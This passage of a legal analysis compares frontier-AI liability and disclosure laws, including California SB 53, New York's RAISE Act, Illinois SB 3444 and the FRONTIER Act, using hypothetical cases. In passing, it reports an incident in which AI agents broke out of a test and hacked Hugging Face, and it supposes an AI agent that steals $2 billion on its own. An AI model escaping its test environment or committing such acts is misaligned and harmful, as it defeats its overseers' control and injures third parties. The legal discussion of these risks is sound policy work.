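In California, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risk, secures unreleased model weights and decides whether to release a model. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in that report and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

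| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
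| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's auditors must have no financial stake in the developer, and the developer must give them unredacted documents. The auditors check whether the developer has complied with the framework and disclosure rules and whether its internal controls work, but they do not certify that its models are safe.

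None of the three laws would have required Corvane to fix its filter. Corvane broke the law by releasing the model if its framework promised to repair serious filter failures before release, but probably not if the framework only promised that managers would "consider" test results. Enforcing a company's promises is useful, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less.

The penalties are small. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Corvane's fix would have cost $3 million, so breaking its promise would save the company $2 million even if it were certain to be caught and pay the maximum for one first violation. In both states these penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks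 the law but does not face them.

### Whether a violation helps a victim

Ruiz, the resident who fell ill, could not sue Corvane for violating SB 53, because only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. SB 53 does let employees who work on these risks sue over retaliation. New York's act expressly creates no private right of action. Both acts preserve existing rights and remedies, so Ruiz keeps her negligence claim. New York's act also confirms that a developer may still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

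A violation could help her prove that claim. California's presumption of negligence applies only if the violation caused the injury and the legislature meant to prevent injuries of that kind. An incident report filed late, after the attack, would not have caused her injury. A broken promise to fix the filter is much better evidence, because the attack would have failed if Corvane had kept the promise. Corvane would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law, and that an attack below its thresholds is not the kind of injury the legislature meant to prevent. That argument might defeat the presumption, but a jury could still treat the broken promise as ordinary evidence of carelessness.

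Illinois courts generally treat the breach of a safety statute as prima facie evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. New York courts can treat the breach of a specific statutory duty as negligence in itself, though a judge may be reluctant to do so when the legislature has refused victims a right to sue.

The required documents may be more useful to plaintiffs than the violations. If Corvane's risk assessment mentions users who pose as security researchers, the company can hardly claim that Dunn was unforeseeable. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests, but that exemption alone does not stop Ruiz from demanding Corvane's copies in a lawsuit. When a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

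### New York's first text

The New York legislature originally passed a bill much closer to SB 1047. According to the National Law Review's summary, that version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through one of the four kinds of weapon or through a model's own criminal conduct. The definition therefore helped determine which models developers could not deploy, as well as what they had to disclose.

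The drafters also had to decide when a developer should answer for a crime that someone else commits with its model. An early New York State Senate print of the bill counted such harm only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the criminal to inflict the harm. This uplift test resembles the one in the March version of SB 1047. The commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* quotes a different version, apparently the one that passed, with a test closer to tort law. It required the developer's activities to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the criminal's conduct to be reasonably preventable and foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.

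Suppose a model supplies a missing step in a poisoner's plan. The state could satisfy the earlier test by showing that this step made the attack substantially easier. Under the later test, it would also have to show that such an attack was a probable consequence of releasing the model. If each user has a one-in-ten-million chance of attempting the attack, any particular user is extremely unlikely to try it, but the chance that at least one of ten million users will is about 63 percent. The text does not specify which of these probabilities matters, and the choice between them could decide the case.

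The early print has no exemption for public information. An exemption was less necessary there because a model that repeats a page from a well-known textbook does not make an attack substantially easier.

The amended act dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the test for intervening criminals. It adopted California's definition, including the exemption for public information, and lowered the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act covers smaller disasters, since the casualty threshold fell from 100 people to just over 50. But it is much weaker overall, because a developer that identifies a catastrophic risk only has to disclose how it is managing that risk.

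### What counts as "substantially similar"

All three state laws define catastrophic risk to exclude risk posed by information that a model outputs if the information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from another source. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the three share this exemption. Developers can leave such risk out of their frameworks and assessments. Like SB 1047's exemption, this one does not cover a model's own conduct.

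SB 1047's exemption depended on whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere. The newer wording doesn't mention an ordinary person. A virology paper that anyone can download is therefore probably "publicly accessible" even if only virologists understand it, so a model that quotes the paper would not add to catastrophic risk as defined.

SB 53's requirement that the information be public in a similar form helps the state when a model combines many public facts into a working procedure. Under SB 1047, a developer could have argued that the exemption covered this case, but under SB 53 it would have to find a comparable published procedure.

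The exemption is harder to apply when a model explains the virology paper step by step to a beginner, and no court has ruled on that question. The developer would argue that the information is the same and only the wording has changed. The state would argue that the form differs in the way that matters most, because a beginner could use the explanation but not the paper. I think the state's reading is better, because the word "form" would add little if the exemption depended only on the underlying facts.

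### When another model already gives the answer

Under these laws, the public copy must also come from a source other than a "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The definition sets no minimum model size.

In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $4 million on computing to train an open-weight model called Tarn, using far fewer than 10^26 operations. Several websites let anyone use Tarn for free, and it answers a dangerous question about a chemical weapon. Corvane's new frontier model gives the same answer, and Corvane argues that this adds nothing to what the public could already learn.

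That argument fails under the three state laws. Tarn is a foundation model, so it does not count as a public source, and Corvane must still include the risk in its assessment. The argument could have succeeded under SB 1047, which excluded only covered models and their derivatives as public sources. Tarn is too small and cheap to be a covered model. If it was also not a derivative of one, and an ordinary person could reasonably get the answer from it, the information would have counted as public.

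| Where else the answer is available | Public source under SB 1047? | Public source under the three state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary web page | Yes, if an ordinary person could reasonably find it | Yes, if the form is substantially similar |
| Tarn, a small general-purpose model | Yes, if an ordinary person could reasonably use it | No |
| An open-weight model above SB 1047's thresholds | No | No |
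| A fine-tuned version of that larger model | No | No |
| A small model that only designs proteins | Yes, if an ordinary person could reasonably use it | Yes, if the form is substantially similar |

Under the narrower exemption, a developer cannot disregard a risk just because an earlier model made the same dangerous information available. Otherwise, each general-purpose model that leaked such information would reduce the risks that later developers had to consider. The drawback is that Corvane must assess a risk that its model may barely increase. That burden is modest when the consequence is a disclosure, but the objection would be more serious if the same wording triggered a ban or strict liability.

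The definition also covers only models that "materially contribute" to the harm, and Corvane could argue that its model does not, because Tarn is easily available online. A court would probably be wary of this argument, because accepting it would let foundation models count as public sources after the legislature had excluded them.

The exemption also leaves a loophole, since it may apply once someone posts Tarn's answer on a public forum, which is not a foundation model. The state could argue that Tarn is still the real source, but the laws do not require courts to trace where a web page got its text.

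### The FRONTIER Act's two filters

A bill in the US House of Representatives would replace much of this state legislation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same thresholds as the states, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, but changes the list of incidents. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause and drops the requirement that the model's help be "expert-level", so a larger version of Dunn's attack could qualify.

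The bill excludes public information in two places. Its weapons clause covers only "assistance that is not publicly available", and a separate exclusion repeats the states' exemption for information that is already public in a substantially similar form.

The first filter could undo the limit in the second because it does not exclude foundation models as public sources. Corvane could point to Tarn and argue that the assistance was already available to the public. If a court agreed, the risk would fall outside the weapons clause, and Corvane would not need the second exemption. The government could answer that Congress would not have written "other than a foundation model" in one clause if the other made it irrelevant in most weapons cases. Both readings are plausible, and a short amendment could settle the matter.

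Read literally, the first filter treats the model's own help as publicly available once Corvane releases the model to everyone. The sponsors clearly did not intend this. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes assistance "not otherwise publicly available", but the bill's clause omits the word "otherwise".

These words matter more in the federal bill. Its definition determines what developers disclose, as in the states, but it also limits the commerce secretary's power to suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The government could not use any other power to restrict a model on that ground. If a model's help falls outside the definition because the information is available from a public source, the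 secretary could not use the emergency power to address that risk.

The largest developers would need a licensed outside organization to assess their safeguards. These organizations would be immune from lawsuits over losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. Developers get no such immunity, so a broader definition of catastrophic risk would add to their burden while extending their assessors' immunity.

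The assessors' standard is also weaker than negligence law in one respect. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a $3 million fix would prevent a $1.2 billion attack that has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is $12 million, so a developer that skips the fix is negligent under the formula P × L > B. But if the model's expected benefits are worth $1 billion, they outweigh the $12 million risk, and an assessor could find the safeguards acceptable without the fix.

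### What Congress would displace

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the bar appears to cover laws already on the books, because it extends to enforcement and Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

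States would keep their generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. They could also continue to protect minors, regulate businesses and people that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases of AI systems. The bill does not mention tort law, but negligence law applies to everyone, so Ruiz's ordinary claim should survive under the first exception.

The FRONTIER Act could still preempt claims that a developer should have warned the public. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case about medical devices, the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" also displaced duties under tort law. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "requirement", and a developer could argue that a duty to warn is an obligation to disclose. The exception for general laws is a good answer to that argument, but it would be stronger if it expressly mentioned tort claims. Ruiz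 would also find it harder to use a violation of SB 53 as evidence of negligence if that law became unenforceable.

The bill also does not delay preemption, but it gives developers a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. States might therefore be unable to enforce their own framework requirements for up to a year before the federal ones begin.

The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). That draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*,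 2026). The FRONTIER Act partly answers the objection to preemption by limiting preemption to three areas, but its preemption clause has no end date.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, asked for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and for new language in the bill on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). No AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

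## Illinois SB 3444: critical harm as the boundary of immunity

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, before Illinois enacted its disclosure law, SB 315. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that met certain conditions could not "be held liable for critical harms," meaning very large harms, that its frontier model caused. A broader definition of critical harm would therefore have prevented more victims from recovering compensation from the developer.

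### The threshold applies to weapons too

A critical harm under SB 3444 is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. A frontier model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through its own conduct, without meaningful human intervention, if that conduct would be a crime for a human.

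Some press accounts misread this definition. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) listed the use of AI to develop such weapons as a separate kind of critical harm, alongside the thresholds of 100 casualties and $1 billion. In the bill, such a weapon is one way of causing critical harm, and the harm must still reach one of those thresholds. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent that killed twelve people, the developer would be immune on Tech Newsday's reading, but the victims' families could sue under the actual text.

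The definition of a frontier model also favours developers. SB 3444 uses the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, but a model has to exceed only one of them, so more models are eligible for protection.

Dunn's attack on the water utility is too small to be a critical harm, so Ruiz would keep her negligence claim against Corvane. If the attack had injured 400 people, Corvane would want to show that it met the bill's definition, which includes conduct that would amount to "aiding and abetting" a crime. Corvane could argue that its model did this without anyone at the company being involved in the answer. Ruiz would reply that the model was only a tool and that Dunn's requests were meaningful human intervention.

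### How a developer would qualify

To be immune, the developer must not have caused the critical harm intentionally or recklessly. Ordinary carelessness would not remove the immunity, which would also defeat a claim for strict product liability. Recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. Corvane's managers had a report that the filter failed and released the model anyway, so a jury might well find them reckless. They could answer that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack was not substantial. The bill does not assign the burden of proof on this point, and that burden could decide a close case.

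The developer must also have published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model. The protocol must summarize how the developer tests for critical harm, sets risk thresholds, reduces risks, secures unreleased weights and monitors a model that it deploys itself. It must also explain "whether and how" outsiders assess the model, so a developer could apparently comply by stating that none do. The bill does not require the protocol to keep risk below any particular level. The developer only has to follow the protocol "prior to the release", so a company that promised to monitor for misuse could stop soon after launch and still be immune.

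The remaining condition is that the developer publish a transparency report when it releases the model. The report must name the model and summarize the test results and the steps taken to address the risks. The developer may redact both documents to protect trade secrets, proprietary information or the model's security.

A developer can skip the protocol and the report if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. This is sensible for a minor update. The comparison must be with a model the developer actually evaluated, which limits how much a model can change through a series of small updates without a new evaluation. The ban on recklessness still applies.

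The bill also gives developers two other ways to comply. A developer that has written a similar protocol counts as compliant if it agrees to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose models. It can instead sign an agreement with a US federal agency. That agreement must give the agency access to the developer's models for research, help it evaluate them for dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about evaluations of models that are already public. The models do not have to do well in these evaluations. The developer must certify the agreement to the state's Attorney General, and a false certification violates the act, but the bill contains no penalty for it.

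These shortcuts are loosely drafted. A developer qualifies for the European one by agreeing to be bound, and the bill does not say that it must then obey. Each shortcut also satisfies the whole subsection that contains the conditions, including the one about recklessness, so a reckless developer could argue that its federal agreement made it immune. A court would probably reject that argument, because nobody "complies" with a rule by having a particular state of mind, but one more sentence in the bill would have ruled it out.

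The easiest route to immunity is in the bill's last section, under which a developer complies with the act if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, so they could have claimed immunity in Illinois based on work they had to do anyway.

### Ninety-nine victims and a hundred

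Suppose Corvane publishes a protocol, follows it and releases its report on time, but its engineers forget to test the chemical-weapons filter in one language. An attacker who writes in that language gets the missing step for making a nerve agent, makes it and releases it in a railway station. Corvane was negligent but not reckless, and the seriously injured victims have claims worth an average of $3 million each.

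If 99 people are seriously injured, the harm is not critical and Corvane owes 99 × $3 million = $297 million. If 100 people are, the harm is critical and Corvane owes nothing. For *n* serious injuries and less than $1 billion of property damage, Corvane owes

$3 million × *n* if *n* is 99 or less, and $0 if *n* is 100 or more.

If there is a hundredth victim, none of the 100 receives compensation, even though Corvane was just as careless as in the case with 99. Compensation also drops to nothing when property damage rises from $999 million to $1 billion. Economists would expect such a rule to change which precautions a developer pays for, because the worst outcomes would cost it the least.

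The threshold would also distort the trial. Corvane's lawyers would want to show that more people were seriously injured, while the victims' lawyers would have to argue that someone's injury was not serious. The bill does not define "serious injury". If one victim's lungs fail a year later, the others might lose claims that were sound when they filed suit.

Unlike the enacted state laws, SB 3444 does not require the harm to come from a single incident. If one attack injures 60 people and another injures 40, a developer might add the injuries together to reach 100 and claim immunity for both attacks.

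The developer is immune from liability for "critical harms", which the bill defines as deaths, serious injuries and property damage on the required scale. Read literally, this definition would oddly allow a commuter with a week-long cough to sue after the attack on the station, but not one with permanent nerve damage. A judge might avoid this result by treating the whole attack as the critical harm, but that would extend the immunity beyond the words of the definition.

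### Which claims survive

The bill protects only developers. Victims could still sue the attacker, or a business that carelessly deployed the model, though an attacker like Dunn rarely has money. An Illinois statute also cannot bar claims under federal law, and a court applying another state's tort law might not honour the immunity. The table covers cases where Illinois law applies and the developer met the publication conditions.

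| What happened | Could victims sue the developer for negligence? |
|---|---|
| A nerve agent made with the model's help kills 12 people | Yes |
| The same weapon kills 100 people | No |
| It kills 100 people, and the developer consciously ignored the risk | Yes |
| An AI agent, acting alone, steals $2 billion | No |
| A person uses software the model wrote to injure 300 people | Probably, unless the model's help counts as its own criminal conduct |

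The whole act would stop applying if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. A federal disclosure law such as the FRONTIER Act could therefore have ended the immunity in Illinois without mentioning lawsuits. The bill does not settle whether a developer would remain immune for harm that happened before the act stopped applying.

### Why an exemption for public information would have helped victims

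Unlike SB 1047 and the enacted state laws, SB 3444 has no public-availability exemption. Adding one would have narrowed the developer's immunity.

Suppose the nerve agent injures 100 people and every step the model supplied was already in a library book. Under the bill as written, the harm is critical and Corvane is immune. If the bill included SB 53's exemption, harm from that information would not be critical harm, and the victims could sue.

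The plaintiffs might still lose. Corvane would argue that the attacker could have used the book, so the injuries would have happened without its carelessness. An exemption would have restored the claims in which but-for causation is hardest to prove. Corvane would also have needed to show that the information was not public to the extent required for immunity, while arguing that it was easily available to defeat causation. It could make both arguments in the alternative, but a jury would probably notice the conflict.

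### OpenAI's support and Anthropic's objection

OpenAI backed the bill in the spring of 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for it, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that drew on reporting by Wired and Politico. She warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said state laws could work if they led toward a common federal system. A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology.

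These are reasons for uniform safety rules, but not for making a negligent developer immune. A better defence of the bill would be that it offered immunity in exchange for transparency, although California already required large developers to be transparent.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (quoted in Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). "All liability" is an overstatement, since the bill would still allow claims for harm below the threshold and claims for recklessness. His underlying objection, that a transparency law should also keep companies accountable, is stronger.

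Anthropic preferred SB 3261, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed a day before Cunningham's bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* defines catastrophic risk as SB 53 does, including the exemption for public information. When a risk meets that definition, the developer has more to do:

- A large developer must publish and follow a plan that would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if it worked.
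- It must hire an outside auditor every year and send the Attorney General a summary of the risks from its internal use of models at least every three months.
- It must not use or release a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

The ban on unreasonably risky models resembles the one in SB 1047 and applies even when a company uses a model only internally. SB 3261 also requires companies with large chatbots to plan for risks to children, including self-harm and severe emotional distress.

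SB 3261 would make chatbot providers and large frontier developers assess and report the risks. Only the Attorney General could seek a penalty for a violation, up to $50,000 for a chatbot provider and $1 million for a large frontier developer. This is weaker than Munis's description, which said the bill would hold developers "liable" if a model caused such harm to a child. An injured child's family would still have to rely on a tort claim, which SB 3261 would not take away. That is the main difference between the two bills for someone like Ruiz.

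In May, OpenAI backed away from the bill's immunity clause. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a Transformer report that quotes new written testimony from Niedermeyer: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had been silent on the immunity. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's structure, because developers have to publish the protocol and report only if they want the immunity. Without that clause, the bill would require almost nothing of them. Both companies then endorsed SB 315, which grew out of SB 3261 and became law without its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

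### What outside experts made of the bargain

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because fault usually does not matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities and intent would be very hard to prove. She is comparing the bill with strict liability, which courts have not applied to AI developers. The change from ordinary negligence is smaller but still large, because a victim who could have won by proving carelessness would have to prove that the developer knew of a substantial risk and ignored it.

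Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for abnormally dangerous capabilities, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI considered SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. He suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that 90 percent of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question apparently did not mention the conditions attached to the immunity, so the poll measures opinion of the general idea more than of this bill.

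Nuclear power is the most useful comparison. US law caps what nuclear operators owe, but the cap comes with insurance pools that pay victims. According to PPC Land, those pools paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. SB 3444 would have created no fund, so victims of a careless developer could have sought compensation only from the attacker, a deployer or the public. Weil also pointed out that regulators know fairly well how to prevent nuclear accidents, while nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. Limiting liability is easier to defend when safety rules can take the place of lawsuits.

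In April, Cunningham told Politico that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. The bill's official status page, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended its committee deadline three times. On May 22 the bill went back to the Assignments Committee without a recorded vote. It never became law, and it will lapse in January 2027, when the current General Assembly ends.

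### The dispute over federal immunity

The debate over AI liability moved to Congress in September. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed it. On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the labs were asking for "a liability exemption" and that Congress should not grant one. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," he said, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026).

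Bessent repeated the refusal on CNBC six days later. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he complained that the labs were warning of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield". He also held OpenAI's management responsible for a July incident in which its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

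As FedScoop noted, Amodei's essay had proposed something much narrower, a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. The waiver would reduce the risk of an antitrust suit against competitors that agree to slow down together. It would not stop Ruiz from suing Corvane over the poisoned water. Bessent had somewhat better grounds for suspecting OpenAI, because it had earlier supported SB 3444, but the company had disowned the immunity four months before he spoke.

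Bessent's refusal does not bind Congress, which could still protect developers indirectly. In March, the White House had asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. A federal law that also preempted negligence suits could give developers much of the immunity he rejected.

Relying on lawsuits also works only if victims can win them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, summarized a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubted that victims could win when an AI agent acts on its own. The main federal hacking law requires intent, and it is unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it should be liable. Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, yet "no one could be liable". This outcome is most plausible when every company involved took reasonable care,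 because a victim of carelessness does not have to prove intent. Members of Congress from both parties have since proposed bills to make developers liable for some of this harm.

The administration has also softened its position on regulatory liability. In November its Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, urged federal agencies to limit this liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent. Regulatory liability ordinarily means agency penalties, so a company that reported an incident could face a smaller fine and still owe damages to the people it injured.

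## The ARCH Act model bill: catastrophic harm as the trigger for strict liability

In July, two months before Bessent's testimony, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, as a template for state legislatures. The bill would make some AI developers liable even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. As of early December 2026, no legislature appears to have introduced it.

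Under this bill, a developer is strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", so a broader definition would expose developers to more claims.

### Four kinds of catastrophic harm

An AI model must have caused the harm, which must result in at least one of the following:

- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness for 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
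- more than $1 billion of damage to property.

The bill counts deaths and injuries separately, so a disaster that kills 99 people and injures 499 meets neither threshold. It does not require a weapon, a cyberattack or criminal conduct. If a model gave bad medical advice that killed 100 patients, its developer would be liable.

The infrastructure clause sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage. It covers critical infrastructure as defined in federal law, plus anything whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. Dunn's attack on the water utility is too small for the other three categories, but it could qualify as a significant disruption of the water supply. Ruiz could then recover from Corvane without relying on the weak filter or the testers' report. Unlike SB 1047, the ARCH Act gives victims a right to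 sue.

Even the bakery that closed for a week might have a claim, because it suffered from the disruption. Corvane would answer that strict liability has traditionally covered only physical harm, and the bill does not settle whether that limit applies.

### Adding up a year of incidents

California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. The ARCH Act also adds up the deaths that one developer's models cause over any twelve months, and does the same for injuries.

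Suppose that three things go wrong with Corvane's frontier model in one year. In January, a hospital assistant built on it recommends wrong doses and 45 patients die. In June, an agent running on it misdirects trains and 30 passengers die. In November, a man uses it to make a poison gas and kills 40 people. None of these incidents is catastrophic alone, but together they are:

45 + 30 + 40 = 115 deaths.

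Corvane is now strictly liable for all 115 deaths, including those in January, although nobody could have sued under the act before November. If each family's claim is worth $3 million, it owes $345 million. If the gas had killed 24 people, the total would have been 99 and Corvane would have owed nothing under the act. If the attack had come the following February, more than a year after the hospital deaths, only 70 deaths would have fallen within the same twelve months.

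The January families would still have time to sue, because the limit is six years from the discovery of the injury. A family that had already settled for a small sum would be in a harder position, because the bill overrides contract terms that limit liability but does not mention settlements.

Under the ARCH Act, the hundredth death gives everyone a claim that does not require proof of negligence, so Corvane's lawyers would try to bring the count below 100 by showing that one of the dead had died of something else. Illinois's SB 3444 would instead have ended everyone's negligence claims at the hundredth victim. An earlier proposal by the Future of Life Institute (2024) had a middle tier, which would have presumed that developers of somewhat less capable systems were negligent unless they proved otherwise. The ARCH Act leaves victims of smaller disasters to existing law, but a similar presumption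 for them would make the change at 100 deaths less abrupt.

The property clause omits the words that limit the total to one developer's models, so a plaintiff could try to add damage caused by other developers' models. It also covers only "damage to property", while SB 53 covers loss of property too. An AI agent that stole $2 billion might therefore not have caused catastrophic harm under the ARCH Act.

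### Who pays

Liability is joint and several along the "chain of development", meaning that victims can collect the full amount from any frontier developer that contributed to the model. Suppose Corvane trains a base model, and another frontier developer, Halden, fine-tunes it into an agent that causes $2 billion of damage. The victims can collect the full $2 billion from Corvane. If a court attributes 70 percent of the harm to Halden, Corvane can then seek $1.4 billion from it. If Halden is bankrupt, Corvane, rather than the victims, bears that loss.

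The chain includes only companies that have directed a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. If a start-up had done the fine-tuning, Corvane would have been the only company in the chain. The bill exempts independent deployers, businesses that build the model into their products, resellers, cloud providers, suppliers of data and tools, ordinary users and universities. The exemption does not cover other claims, so victims could still sue a careless hospital for negligence.

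The bill's exemption names universities, so it would cover Ramakrishnan's imagined university, which carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases. If misdiagnoses killed 100 patients, the original developer would be strictly liable. The bill justifies this on the grounds that smaller companies have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), developers use contracts to push responsibility onto these companies.

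The bill voids any contract that requires someone else to indemnify or defend a frontier developer against liability under the act. It also bars developers from using terms of service to force victims into arbitration or cap their damages. Read literally, however, the ban on indemnities would void liability insurance, because insurers promise to indemnify and defend their customers. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since insurance helps victims get paid. An exception for licensed insurers would fix the problem.

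### When the model repeats a textbook

The ARCH Act has no public-availability exemption. Suppose an attacker kills 150 people with a chemical weapon, using a procedure that Corvane's model copied from a textbook. SB 53's definition would exclude the risk posed by that information. Under the ARCH Act, Corvane's liability depends on whether the harm was "caused by" the model, and the bill does not define those words.

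Victims would still have to prove causation. The Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a model jury instruction, makes a defendant liable only for harm "proximately caused" by the dangerous activity. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, a case reproduced by Open Casebook, the court adopted strict liability for blasting but sent the case back because the parties disputed whether the blasts had damaged the house.

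The victims lose if the attacker owned the textbook and would have used it anyway, or if Tarn, the small open-weight model, would have given him the same passage. But if he would never have found the procedure without Corvane's model, the model was a but-for cause, even though the book was in every university library. An exemption like SB 53's would still free Corvane from strict liability.

Corvane would then argue that the murderer's own decision broke the chain of causation. The bill bars a developer from arguing that its model acted autonomously, but it does not mention crimes by people. It also lacks the words "materially enabled", which SB 1047 and SB 3444 used to cover a model that helps a human attacker. The drafters evidently wanted to cover such cases, since the institute's summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm, and they should have included them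 in the definition.

Strict liability makes causation easier to prove in one respect. Ruiz would only have to show that Dunn would have failed without the model, not that a repaired filter would have stopped him. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. He suspects that judges might dismiss more of these cases for weak proof of causation under strict liability, because they would not see evidence of carelessness.

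### Loose drafting

The bill repeatedly uses the term "high-capability AI model" without defining it. It probably means "frontier AI model", which the bill does define, but the difference matters because the bill excludes single-purpose tools from "high-capability" models and never expressly excludes them from "frontier" models. The numbering of the definitions also skips from paragraph 3 to paragraph 5.

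The most consequential problem is that the bill declares the development, training and release of a frontier model "an abnormally dangerous activity within the meaning of the common law" without setting a minimum level of harm. Common law already imposes strict liability for physical harm from such activities, however many people are hurt, and the bill preserves all common-law claims. A single injured patient could therefore argue that the act makes Corvane strictly liable to her. The institute's summary describes the activity as ultrahazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm", but the bill's text does not contain that limit. Corvane would have to rely on the title and the statement of purpose, which mention only catastrophic harm.

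The act would also apply wherever the harm happened, as long as someone could access the model from the state that adopted it. One small state could therefore set the liability rule for disasters across the country, although developers would surely challenge that reach in court.

### The common-law test for abnormally dangerous activities

A legislature can declare an activity abnormally dangerous. Without such a statute, a court has to apply a test, and many courts use the six factors in the Second Restatement of Torts. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) quotes most of these factors.

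| Factor | Applied to frontier AI |
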